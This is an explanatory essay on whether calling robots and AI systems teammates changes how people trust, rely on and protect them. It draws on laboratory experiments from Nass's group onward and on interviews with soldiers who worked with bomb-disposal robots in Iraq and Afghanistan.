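# Whether calling machines partners changes how people trust and protect them

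## What the question means and how trust and protection are measured

People who build, buy and use robots and AI systems often describe them as teammates, partners or employees instead of tools. Armies and engineers use the phrase "human-machine teaming" for designing autonomous systems to work with people on shared tasks, and companies use similar language for office software. Since the 1990s, psychologists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with equipment) have asked whether such descriptions change how people treat a machine. People might trust it more and check its work less. They might also care about it enough to accept some loss or danger to keep it from harm.

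Researchers use the term framing for introducing or describing the same machine in different ways. For example, an instructor might give a squad a ground robot, an uncrewed land vehicle that a soldier usually drives remotely and that military sources call a UGV, and describe it as a piece of equipment. A second squad might receive the same model from an instructor who introduces it as the newest member of the team. The second squad might believe the robot's readings more readily, hesitate before sending it towards a bomb, or feel worse when it blows up. The squad might also behave exactly like the first, because after a week of driving the robot everyone knows what it can do.

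### Separating the words from the machine

Two squads could trust and protect their machines differently for reasons other than the role label, which is the word others use for the machine's place in the work, such as tool, support, teammate or employee. The squads may differ in role perception, which is what users believe that place to be, whatever the label. The machine's appearance and behaviour can also have an effect, since eyes, a voice or lifelike movement can encourage anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to something that is not human) even if nobody calls the machine a teammate. Some machines are more useful than others, and people have good reason to trust and look after a machine that does its job.

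Calling an AI system a teammate does not always make people see it as one. In a vignette experiment, where people judge a described situation instead of living through it, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (*Working With AI*, 2026) asked participants to imagine a working day with an AI system described as either a tool or a teammate. Participants then rated the system from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 27.67 in the tool group and 30.60 in the teammate group, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups saw the system as closer to a tool. People who did see the AI as more of a teammate reported a much stronger sense of team cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. But the two questionnaires asked about similar feelings, and the researchers had not managed to make participants see the AI as a teammate, so the correlation is weak evidence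 of what a label does.

Comparisons from ordinary working life have the same weakness. A firm may call only its most capable AI system a teammate, so the extra trust may reflect better software. A soldier may start calling a robot a teammate because he already trusts it after it has found several bombs. Random assignment deals with both problems. The researcher writes two introductions for the same machine and randomly chooses which one each participant gets. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in their experience with robots, their general readiness to trust, and everything else, including things the researcher didn't measure. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would produce, the introduction is the cause. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when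 the introductions had no effect.

Randomisation isolates the effect of the label only if the two introductions are otherwise identical, and many are not. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, the teammate text described an AI that communicated and worked interdependently with people, while the tool text described more mechanical collaboration. If the ratings had differed, either the label or the described behaviour could have been the cause. The same caution applies to personified robots, which have a name, a character or a life story, because a life story gives people much more to respond to than a one-word role.

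### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of studies on automation. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because a user doesn't need trust when they can see at a glance that an answer is right, or when they have nothing to lose if it is wrong.

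Trust, by this definition, is an attitude. Lee and See distinguished it from reliance, which is behavior such as following advice, leaving the autopilot on or skipping a check. Other things also affect reliance, such as workload. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they are too busy to do the job by hand. Patton (2023) found in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that people used automation more when they trusted it highly and had less confidence in themselves.

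How much people trust something can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students had high trust in human experts but rarely turned to them, and had low trust in AI but used it heavily. One explained that AI was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 military aviators at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory on simulated flight tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their stated trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation, but they were more likely to follow its prompts when their workload was higher. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, but the result is consistent with a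 review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, which found that published correlations between trust and use across people were quite low on average. A study that shows only that the word "teammate" raises trust scores therefore doesn't show that people will check the machine's work less.

Trust has at least two parts. Cognitive trust is the judgement that a machine or person is competent and reliable. Affective trust is the feeling that a machine or person cares about one's interests, and questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I believe that the AI is acting in my best interests". A friendly label may influence affective trust more than cognitive trust, because calling a robot a teammate gives the user no direct information about its error rate, though users may still infer competence from the word.

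Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals such as brain activity. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that different methods capture different parts of the trust process. Questionnaires are inexpensive and measure the attitude most directly, but a single rating at the end of a session misses how trust rises and falls during the work. Behaviour shows what people do but not why. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy.

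### Calibrated trust, with numbers

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is at the task.

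Suppose an AI system summarises 100 contracts a week and gets 80 right. A user who expects about 80 correct summaries is well calibrated overall. A user who expects 95 trusts the system too much, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little. But the user also needs to know how accuracy varies by type of contract. The system gets 57 of the 60 routine contracts right, but only 23 of the 40 unusual ones. Checking a summary takes five minutes and always reveals any error. Each error that slips through takes an hour to repair.

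| What the user checks | Minutes checking | Errors missed | Minutes repairing | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Only the 60 routine contracts | 300 | 17 | 1,020 | 1,320 |
| All 100 contracts | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Only the 40 unusual contracts | 200 | 3 | 180 | 380 |

Checking the unusual contracts and letting the routine ones through takes the least time overall. Checking the wrong 60 takes more time than checking nothing. Suppose the company starts calling the system a teammate and its users relax. Someone who used to check everything drops the routine checks and saves 120 minutes a week. Someone who used to check only the unusual contracts stops checking and loses 820 minutes a week. The label makes both users check less, and whether that helps depends on what they checked before. It also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If each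 one wasted ten hours instead of one, checking all 100 contracts would take the least time of the four habits.

People rely on machines too little as well as too much. Participants in a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI by relying on it too little, and were misled on 1.7% of opportunities by relying on it too much. Patton notes that people working with automation are often less accurate than the automation alone, because they fail to recognise when its recommendations are right. So a description that raises trust does not necessarily do harm.

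To tell useful reliance from harmful reliance, a researcher needs to know which of the machine's answers are wrong. The usual method is to count the errors people catch, but this can mislead on its own. If 20 of 100 summaries were wrong, a user who rejected them all would catch every error but also discard 80 good summaries. Counting how often people agree with the machine can also mislead, since they may have reached the same answer independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure reliance better. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their minds, which shows when the advice corrected a mistake and when it led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one. Nearly all the experiments used novices, so their results may not carry over to trained operators.

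### Attachment and protection

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular machine, which people may show through distress at its loss. Protective behaviour means taking a risk, giving something up or refraining from an action to keep a machine from being damaged or removed. Either can occur without the other. A soldier can be fond of a robot and still send it towards a bomb, and a technician may handle a robot with great care without feeling anything for it.

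Interviews and questionnaires can measure attachment, but to measure protection, researchers try to observe participants giving up time, money or safety. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) measured how long people hesitated before hitting a small insect-like toy robot with a mallet. They randomly assigned 101 people to different versions of the encounter, and in some versions participants first read a short life story about the robot. The researchers timed hesitation from the end of the instruction to strike until the blow, and scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation they had recorded. In earlier studies they describe, researchers timed how long people took to switch a robot off, counted how often people hit one, or asked which robot people would save in an earthquake. The earthquake question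 is the weakest of these measures of protection because participants give up nothing by answering it.

A donation is easier to interpret because researchers know how much of their own money participants gave up to spare a machine. The risk people will take to protect a machine is the measure closest to what armies worry about and the hardest to study. No ethics board would let a researcher put people in real danger to see whether they rescue a robot, so the evidence has to come from simulations, vignettes and accounts of what soldiers did in the field, where nobody assigned the labels at random.

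Small experiments like these often yield subgroup results, which hold for only some participants or conditions. Such results deserve less weight because a researcher who compares 20 subgroups should expect about one "significant" difference by chance. Darling and colleagues, for example, found after the fact that a story lengthened average hesitation from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds when the robot was motionless, but the difference was small and not significant when the robot moved. They corrected for making four comparisons, which reduces the risk of a chance finding, but the pattern still needs a new experiment to confirm it.

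### Why a label might matter, and the rival explanation

In the proposed causal chain, a user who hears a machine called a teammate comes to see it as one and credits it with something like a mind. Psychologists call this last step mind perception and divide it into agency (planning and acting) and conscious experience (feeling). A machine that seems able to plan may seem more competent, which would raise cognitive trust and perhaps reliance. If it also seems able to feel, people may trust it affectively, grow attached to it and want to protect it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports three studies that compare the labels "tool", "support" and "teammate" and directly test the part of this chain that involves mind perception.

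Any of these links can fail, and the first one did in the study by Hoffmann and colleagues. The low correlations between trust and use also cast doubt on the link from trust to reliance. The link from mind to care has somewhat better support. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that thinking of an AI as sentient changed people's reactions more, on average, than thinking of it as autonomous. But those reactions need not all be kind, because people could see a machine that seems to have feelings as a threat.

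The rival explanation is that people protect what is useful or expensive. A soldier who runs out to recover a ground robot may be attached to it, but may also be thinking that without it a person will have to walk up to the next bomb, or that somebody will have to account for the lost equipment. Randomly assigning the label does not rule out this explanation, because someone who hears that a robot is a member of the team may conclude that it is sophisticated or hard to replace, and protect it for that reason. The label would then have changed the person's behavior without making them feel affection for the robot or perceive a mind in it.

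Darling and colleagues tried to separate feeling for the robot from concern for its value by giving participants a standard empathy questionnaire. People who scored high on concern for others waited an average of 6.39 seconds before striking the robot, compared with 3.55 seconds for those who scored low. This suggests that feeling played a part, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers can't assign empathy at random, and people who are considerate towards others may also be more careful with other people's property. A sharper test would be to tell participants that an identical robot is waiting in the next room and that a replacement would cost them nothing. Participants concerned only with the robot's value should then stop protecting the first one, while those attached to that particular robot should still want to save it.

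## The first experiments on machines as teammates, 1996 to 2007

A group around Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, ran some of the earliest experiments on machines as teammates, using an ordinary desktop computer with no face or voice. The central claim of the group's research programme, called "computers are social actors", is that people apply the rules of human social life to machines even though they know they are dealing with machines. For example, someone may be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

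Reeves, Nass and their colleagues took established findings about how people treat each other and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) counted 35 studies that had replaced real people and places with computers, television and other media. In one of these studies, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a few simple cues to give computers a personality and found that their 48 participants responded to it as people respond to similar human personalities.

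Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution (Heyselaar, 2023, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*). They argued that people evolved quick, automatic reactions to social behaviour because, for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved in a richly social way was alive and usually human. A computer that gives praise triggers those reactions. "We have one social brain," Nass said in Live Science's *Behind The Scenes* (2011). Unlike anthropomorphism in the usual sense, the theory doesn't require people to believe that the machine has human traits. If the theory is right, people should respond socially to a machine that talks and takes turns, whatever it is called, and the word "teammate" might add little.

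### A team name against a shared result

Research on human groups suggested two ways to make people feel like a team, which were to give them a shared identity, meaning a common name or badge, or to make them interdependent, so that each member's result depends on how the whole group does. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested the two separately on 56 undergraduates. They told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team", with a teammate called the "blue computer". Each of the others was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Within each half, the researchers told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that they would be evaluated on their own work alone.

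The students ranked 12 items, including a flashlight, a quart of water and a bottle of salt tablets, by their importance for surviving in a desert. They then exchanged views with the computer about each item and ranked everything again. The experimenters based the computer's ranking on the student's own, so that an item the student ranked second, for example, came fifth on the computer's list. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer displayed the same text to all of them. The experimenters measured how close each final ranking came to the computer's, and used questionnaires for their other measures.

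For each measure, the table gives an F value, which compares the difference between groups with the variation among people within each group. Chance alone tends to produce values around 1, and in this experiment a value above about 4 is statistically significant.

| Measure | Effect of the team name (F) | Effect of the shared evaluation (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of a team with the computer | 0.88 | 12.46 |
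| Feeling similar to the computer | 0.02 | 10.64 |
| Feeling cooperative | 0.02 | 27.90 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 0.02 | 14.34 |
| Rated quality of its information | 0.96 | 8.62 |
| Rated friendliness of its information | 0.62 | 4.92 |
| Closeness of final ranking to the computer's | 0.23 | 10.80 |

Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation scored higher on every measure and changed their rankings more to match the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect on any of these results, whether or not the evaluation was shared.

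Nass and colleagues argued that a larger sample would not have changed this, since all the F values for the name were below 1. That is only partly convincing, because with 28 students on each side, the experiment had somewhat less than an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It is therefore better evidence against a large effect of the name than against a modest one. They also suggested that a name might work only when it leads people to feel interdependent, and half the students had been told outright that they were not. A company that calls its software a teammate usually doesn't say whether users and the software are interdependent, and users may infer from the word that they will succeed or fail together. The experiment had no group that was left to infer this from the name alone.

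The experimenter also established the shared evaluation with only a sentence, and the computer was the same for everyone, so in that sense the experiment did find an effect of framing. But the sentence tied students' marks to the computer's performance, which gave them a practical reason to listen to its advice whether or not they felt part of a team. The conclusion that people treat a computer teammate just like a human one also goes further than the design allows, because no student worked with a human partner and the comparison was with earlier studies of human groups.

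The 1996 experiment tested the team label and shared colour and found no effect from either, but later summaries have often credited the label. *Talking body* (2024) describes Nass's work as showing that people viewed a computer more positively when it was labelled a teammate, and *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* (2017) attributes the more positive view to sharing a team colour.

### Calling a robot a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor

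In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Hinds, Roberts and Jones tested role labels on a robot. Each of their 292 student participants spent about 20 minutes collecting parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip. The participant read out a list and took the parts from drawers, while Chip said where to find them and carried the bins. Chip was either a man, a robot with a face, hair and a baseball cap, or the same robot in an angular metallic casing. The written instructions described Chip as the participant's subordinate, peer or supervisor. The man who played the human Chip also secretly drove and spoke for both versions of the robot. He used the same script in every condition and didn't know which label the participant had read. About a fifth of those who worked with a robot suspected that it wasn't autonomous, but excluding them did not change the pattern of results.

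To measure reliance, the researchers built five snags into the task, such as a drawer that was one part short, and counted from video how often participants failed to consult Chip when Chip had better information. Questionnaires measured how responsible participants felt and how they shared out credit and blame. These are the averages for the two robots combined:

| Label given to the robot | Reliance (1 to 5) | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) | Credit to the robot (1 to 7) | Blame on the robot (1 to 7) |
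|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

The differences in reliance and felt responsibility could have been due to chance. Hinds and colleagues had expected people to defer to a robot supervisor, but participants gave it significantly less credit and more blame. They compared this to the comic strip *Dilbert*, in which everyone knows the boss is useless. The questionnaire may have contributed to the result because it referred to the robot by its role instead of as a "partner", and people may be more willing to agree that "my supervisor" is to blame than that "my peer" is.

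"Peer" is the label closest to "teammate", and it produced nearly the same results as "subordinate". Participants may not have taken in the "peer" label. When asked how much of a leading role they had, they averaged 4.54 out of 7 with a subordinate, 4.36 with a peer and 3.58 with a supervisor, so only "supervisor" clearly changed how they saw their own position. Reliance also had little room to rise, because it averaged 4.58 out of 5 overall.

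The robot's looks had a clearer effect on participants' sense of responsibility than its title did. Participants felt more responsible for the task with the metallic robot (5.02) than with the human-like one (4.64), and most responsible when the metallic robot was also their subordinate (5.24). They didn't rely on the metallic robot significantly less. Across the experiment, felt responsibility and reliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). People might therefore feel less responsible for work they do with a human-like machine, even if they rely on it no more than on a metallic one.

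### The case against robot teammates

By 2007 Nass himself had turned against the word "teammate." In *Can robots be teammates?*, he and Victoria Groom, a graduate student at Stanford, challenged the growing assumption among robot designers that robots would succeed as members of human teams. "Simply put, robots fail as teammates," they wrote. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes that line in *Hitting the Books* to support his own later objection to the term.

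Groom (2008), in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, drew on research on human teams to list what team members must do. They must share a goal and a mental model, which is an internal picture of the task and of each other. They must also put the team's needs before their own, see their dependence on each other as good, know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another. A member who falls short may be accepted at first and then rejected when something goes wrong. Groom and Nass thought robots fell short because they had neither humanlike mental models nor a sense of self. Groom added that teammates need conversation to check that they mean the same thing, and that no robot of the time came close to doing this.

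Groom gives the example of a robot that enters a burning building and stays there until it is destroyed. A human teammate's behaviour in danger is fairly predictable because they want to survive. The robot has no such desire, or has only a rule about danger that fails in this case, and the people counting on it feel frustrated and even betrayed.

Groom and Nass argued that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to expect a human standard of behaviour from it, and that "when expectations go unmet, a negative response is unavoidable". The word also leads designers to focus on one very demanding role. Groom describes two more modest ones: the task completer, which carries out a job that a person sets, and the tool, which extends its operator's reach. Designers must still consider how people react socially to robots in these roles. Groom cites a study of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners in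 which half the families formed some kind of social relationship with the machine, although nobody had introduced it as a teammate.

One reply is that a teammate can be defined by what it does for the others, even if it has no needs or feelings of its own. Navy Times' *learning how to work with your robot colleagues* (2018) takes this approach, requiring a robot teammate to represent its own role and those of its teammates, anticipate what they might need, and share their knowledge of the goal and situation. Most of Groom's list can be restated in terms of function. For example, a robot without needs can't put its own needs before the team's. Shared mental models seem harder to restate, but Groom concedes that a system might be enough if it served a similar purpose and looked like a mental model to the people involved. The point about conversation is also weaker now that people talk at length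 with chatbots built on large language models.

The functional reply works fairly well against the claim that a robot can't be a teammate, but much less well against the claim about expectations. An engineer can define "teammate" narrowly in a specification, but the soldier or nurse who hears the word will take it in its ordinary sense, and may still expect the robot to look after itself in a fire. Groom and Nass argued, mainly from research on human teams, that people react worse to a failing machine because someone called it a teammate, but whether they do is an empirical question. The harsh treatment of robot supervisors in the 2004 experiment fits their prediction only loosely, because "supervisor" implies authority as well as membership in the team.

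### Attempts to repeat the findings

*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) reports a close repeat of the 1996 teammate experiment. Sixty students did the desert task and a text-rating task alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included the computer. Team membership made no significant difference overall. Among the 28 students with the most computer experience, those who had the computer on their team rated its information as worse and moved less towards its suggestions. The researchers proposed a "black sheep" effect, in which people accept the computer as a member and then rate it harshly as an embarrassing one. That would fit Groom and Nass's argument well, but the evidence comes from 28 people divided among three groups, and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

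An experiment published in 1994 tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students then rated it either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. With about ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

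Heyselaar concluded that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. That would explain why some later studies found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system and the Alexa assistant, while others found none with familiar machines. But the explanation is a little too flexible, because it requires counting a text chatbot in 2003 as familiar and a robot in 2016 as novel. The original result may also have been a fluke of a very small sample. Heyselaar raises another possibility, that people today may assume all computers are connected and be polite to the computers in both rooms, which would fit the high ratings in both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) adopts the novelty account and predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are still emerging.

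*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 146 studies comparing a machine partner with a human partner of equal performance. On average, people relied on and adapted to the two about equally. Adapting included taking a partner's advice. Behavioural trust differed by 0.02 standard deviations. Stated trust was slightly lower for machines, by 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance. This is roughly what Nass would have predicted, although people may also trust the two equally because both do the job equally well.

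Nass's theory fits the evidence less well for the kind of behaviour that protecting a machine would involve. Zhou and colleagues found that people did less to help or benefit machine partners than human ones, for instance by sharing less money with them, with a gap of 0.65 standard deviations. People also showed less moral concern, such as guilt, towards machine partners, with a gap of 0.38 standard deviations. In *One size fits all?* (2026), researchers gave people a test of everyday considerateness with robots in place of humans, and adapted the setting and materials to suit robots. Participants were still less considerate towards the robots than people are towards each other.

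## Soldiers and their bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003 to 2016

The students who collected parts with the robot Chip in the 2004 experiment spent about 20 minutes with it and lost nothing if it failed. Bomb-disposal technicians in Iraq and Afghanistan worked with the same few robots for months, and a breakdown could mean that a technician had to walk up to a bomb. If people grow attached to machines anywhere, it should be in a job like this. Newspapers reported that soldiers grew attached to their robots, but the most detailed study of these technicians reached a more guarded conclusion.

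### The robots and the work

The American military calls bomb disposal explosive ordnance disposal, or EOD. Improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that insurgents often hid beside roads, were a major threat in both wars. According to figures for 2007 cited in Carpenter's doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (University of Washington, 2013), IEDs caused more than 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq and 50% in Afghanistan. By 2011 there were about 2,000 ground robots in Afghanistan, or one for every 50 troops.

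Two common models were the TALON and the PackBot, low tracked vehicles with cameras and a gripper on an arm. They looked nothing like people, and Singer (2009) described the PackBot in *Robots at War* as a relatively primitive machine.

On a typical job the team stopped at a distance, and one member drove the robot towards the suspicious object by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, watching video from its cameras. The robot could pull the object apart or lay an explosive charge beside it. If the robot couldn't finish the job, which happened fairly often, the team leader usually put on a protective bomb suit and went in person. Technicians told Carpenter about robots that lost radio contact, ran out of battery or spun in circles for no reason anyone could find. Between missions somebody had to charge the robot, repair it and clean the sand out of it, work that University of Washington Magazine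 likened to a caregiver's.

### Names, medals and funerals

Joel Garreau's article *'Bots on the Ground*, published in the Washington Post in May 2007, is the best-known early account of soldiers' fondness for their bomb-disposal robots. It describes a technician who brought a wrecked robot called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop in Iraq and wanted it back instead of a new one. The science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, summarising the Post's reporting, adds that soldiers had nominated several bomb-clearing robots for medals and that the 737th Ordnance Company had promoted a TALON to staff sergeant.

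That November, Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) also described names, honorary promotions and Purple Hearts for robots, putting the promotions and medals in quotation marks. The Purple Heart is a decoration for service members wounded or killed by an enemy. The soldiers made these gestures themselves, and neither account shows that the army officially gave a robot the medal.

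Some soldiers also talked as if the robots had intentions. FoAM, an arts and research group, quotes a soldier whose robot had survived several blasts before it broke down during a mission. The team sent in another robot, and a bomb destroyed it. "It's like he shut down because he knew something bad would happen," the soldier said. That sounds like mind perception, but the soldier could equally have been telling a good story.

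The evidence for the robot funerals is much weaker. An anonymous Reddit user wrote that soldiers he worked with had lost a MARCbot, another type of ground robot, and had awarded it a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star and buried it with a 21-gun salute at Taji, a base north of Baghdad. He added that some people were upset. IEEE Spectrum quoted the comment in an article on Carpenter's dissertation, as did University of Washington Magazine, which wrongly placed Taji in Tajikistan. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* later described military robots in general as having received Purple Hearts and gun salutes.

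Operators told Carpenter about funerals for robots, according to a remark reprinted in Harper's Magazine. But neither that remark nor the Reddit comment names a unit or a date, and the interviews quoted in the dissertation don't mention a funeral. The Taji funeral may well have happened, but it remains an anecdote. The evidence for the promotion is somewhat stronger, since it can be traced to a named company and a newspaper. The habit of naming robots is well documented. At least five technicians described it to Carpenter, and ABC News' *Robot Empathy Could Affect Battlefield Mentality* (2013) notes that some soldiers painted the names on their robots.

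### Carpenter's interviews

Carpenter wanted better evidence than anecdotes, so in 2011 she looked for people who had trained with robots and used them in the field. She searched through Facebook, LinkedIn, emails to ordnance companies, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee houses near bases, but asking participants to suggest others worked best. She hadn't restricted the study to bomb disposal, but all 23 people she interviewed came from that community because her first contacts did. They were 22 men and one woman, with an average age of 34 and an average of 13 years in the military. Fifteen served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps.

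Each participant answered a questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, in a coffee shop or over Skype. The interviews were semi-structured, so Carpenter worked from a list of 12 questions but could follow up on the answers. She asked, for example, how people felt about the robot they had worked with longest and how they divided tasks with it. She and a colleague separately labelled passages in the transcripts, compared their labels and grouped them into themes. Two serving bomb-disposal technicians then reviewed the findings. Carpenter later turned the dissertation into a book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016).

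One of Carpenter's two main themes was how technicians related to each other. They spoke of their colleagues as family and said the work depended on constant talk and on trusting each other's judgement. Carpenter found that they seldom applied these expectations to robots. She called the second theme the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma", in which operators were sure the robot was a machine but hadn't settled on how to treat it. On the questionnaire, they all defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical, but in conversation many also described it in other ways.

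Some operators spoke of the robot as an extension of themselves. David, an Army sergeant (all the names are pseudonyms, including the robots'), called it "an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine, said you could tell an operator's attitude from the way the robot worked. For others it was more like a pet. Wade named his robot Fido because it was "like a dog". Brady called his TALON Elly and coaxed her with "C'mon honey" while she took explosives apart. Connor's team slept in their truck for days at a time with the robot in the centre aisle, and the most junior man named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle with at night.

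Only a few operators came close to calling their robots teammates. Ben, of the Air Force, said that robots "almost become like a team member", and that losing one brought a sense of loss, though nowhere near what he would feel for a wounded friend. He also said that the day after a friend's robot blew up in Iraq, a sign appeared with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?" Carpenter observed that operators who gave robots a status like a teammate's always did so with some humour.

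Jed, a Navy technician, gave most of these descriptions in a single answer about losing a robot. He was angry that somebody had blown it up, and worried because the team was now "one step closer" to having to get out of the truck. Then he felt a little melancholy about "a robot that's given its life to save you". He called it "just a machine, a tool", said he was glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team, and finished with "Poor little fella."

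### What the headlines made of it

The university announced the study in a press release titled *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013). PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented that possibility as Carpenter's conclusion, and Harper's reported that soldiers were "growing too attached" to their robots. The Christian Science Monitor said that soldiers treated robots much as they treated fellow soldiers, which is nearly the opposite of what the dissertation found.

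The operators reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Rashad, an Army technician, said, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable." Several dismissed the idea of emotional attachment, and Aaron said that the most common feeling towards a robot was anger and frustration, because it failed so often. Carpenter also summarises a web survey of 746 soldiers, published by Kolb in 2012, which did not establish that soldiers became emotionally attached to robots in combat. That result does not support the headlines, though it does not rule out attachment either.

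Carpenter's warning was mainly about the future. Her dissertation describes military projects to build robots with legs, hands and even faces. The 23 technicians had not used such machines at work, but she thought operators might respond to them more strongly. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she said in the press release. According to IEEE Spectrum, she suggested designing bomb-disposal robots to seem more like tools. The article's author doubted this would work, since people can give a personality to almost any object.

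### How far the interviews can be trusted

The finding that attachment didn't affect decisions is also weaker than it looks. None of Carpenter's 12 prepared questions covered this. She raised it as a follow-up, doesn't report how many people she asked, and acknowledges that she had less information on this point. In the one full answer she quotes, Brady said "yes and no" when asked whether danger to a robot had ever affected his decisions. He would always rather lose a robot than a person, and he wouldn't miss a particular robot, because the team had spares. But each robot had its quirks, and if he lost one after four months he would have to "learn a whole new robot".

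Brady's answer makes it harder to interpret the earlier test for attachment, which offers people an identical replacement. An operator who has spent months learning how loose a robot's controls are will value it more than a new one of the same model. The technician who wanted Scooby-Doo back may have been grieving, or may have wanted a machine he knew how to drive, or both.

Self-report has other limits here. These technicians took pride in setting their feelings aside during a mission, and it would be embarrassing to admit that fondness for a machine had put a colleague at risk. They might also not have noticed a delay of a few seconds, like the one Darling and colleagues measured, or could easily have forgotten it by the end of the day. Carpenter had no access to missions or mission records, so the study could not have detected such a delay.

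The study's wording may also have encouraged some of the language it recorded. The recruitment flier and the script for the 14 people interviewed over Skype both described research on "human-robot teams". An operator's remark that a robot is almost a team member is therefore slightly weaker evidence of how operators saw their robots. The wording probably didn't produce names like Elly and Fido, which were in use long before the interviews.

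### Whether the attachment or the language came first

Nobody randomly assigned some squads to call their robots "teammates" and others to call them "equipment". The Army sometimes described the robots as teammates. In a 2010 recruitment video that Carpenter describes, a sergeant explains that his unit works in three-man teams, points to a TALON and calls it "our fourth member". Soldiers who had seen the video and soldiers who hadn't used the same robots in the same wars, but no one compared the two groups.

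Attachment can clearly form without the label "partner." The US military officially classified both robots and working dogs as equipment, but dog handlers ignored this. "You can walk away from a damaged tank, but not your dog," said a spokesperson for Lackland Air Force Base whom Carpenter quotes. The comparison is limited because robots don't return affection as dogs do, but it does show that an official category can have very little effect on how soldiers feel.

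Carpenter's interviews suggest that experience with a robot often came before the language people used for it. The longer people had worked with a robot, the more likely they were to name it. Jed said that affection grew "as time goes by", once a robot had done a lot of work that could have killed or injured him. The Reddit user who told the story of the Taji funeral also recalled that his team's TALON got its name after it nearly drove itself off a bridge into the Tigris. If this is the usual order, finding that soldiers were fonder of robots with names would show very little about the effect of naming.

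Attachment didn't always come before naming, though. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, Connor's team voted on names for later robots, choosing those of film stars and musicians, so some of the robots may have had names before anyone had a reason to like them. Jed had served in a younger team that named its robots and an older one that didn't, and he attributed the difference to the younger men's taste for pranks. He didn't say that the older team treated its robots any worse. Names and attachment may also strengthen each other, and interviews held years afterwards can't separate their effects.

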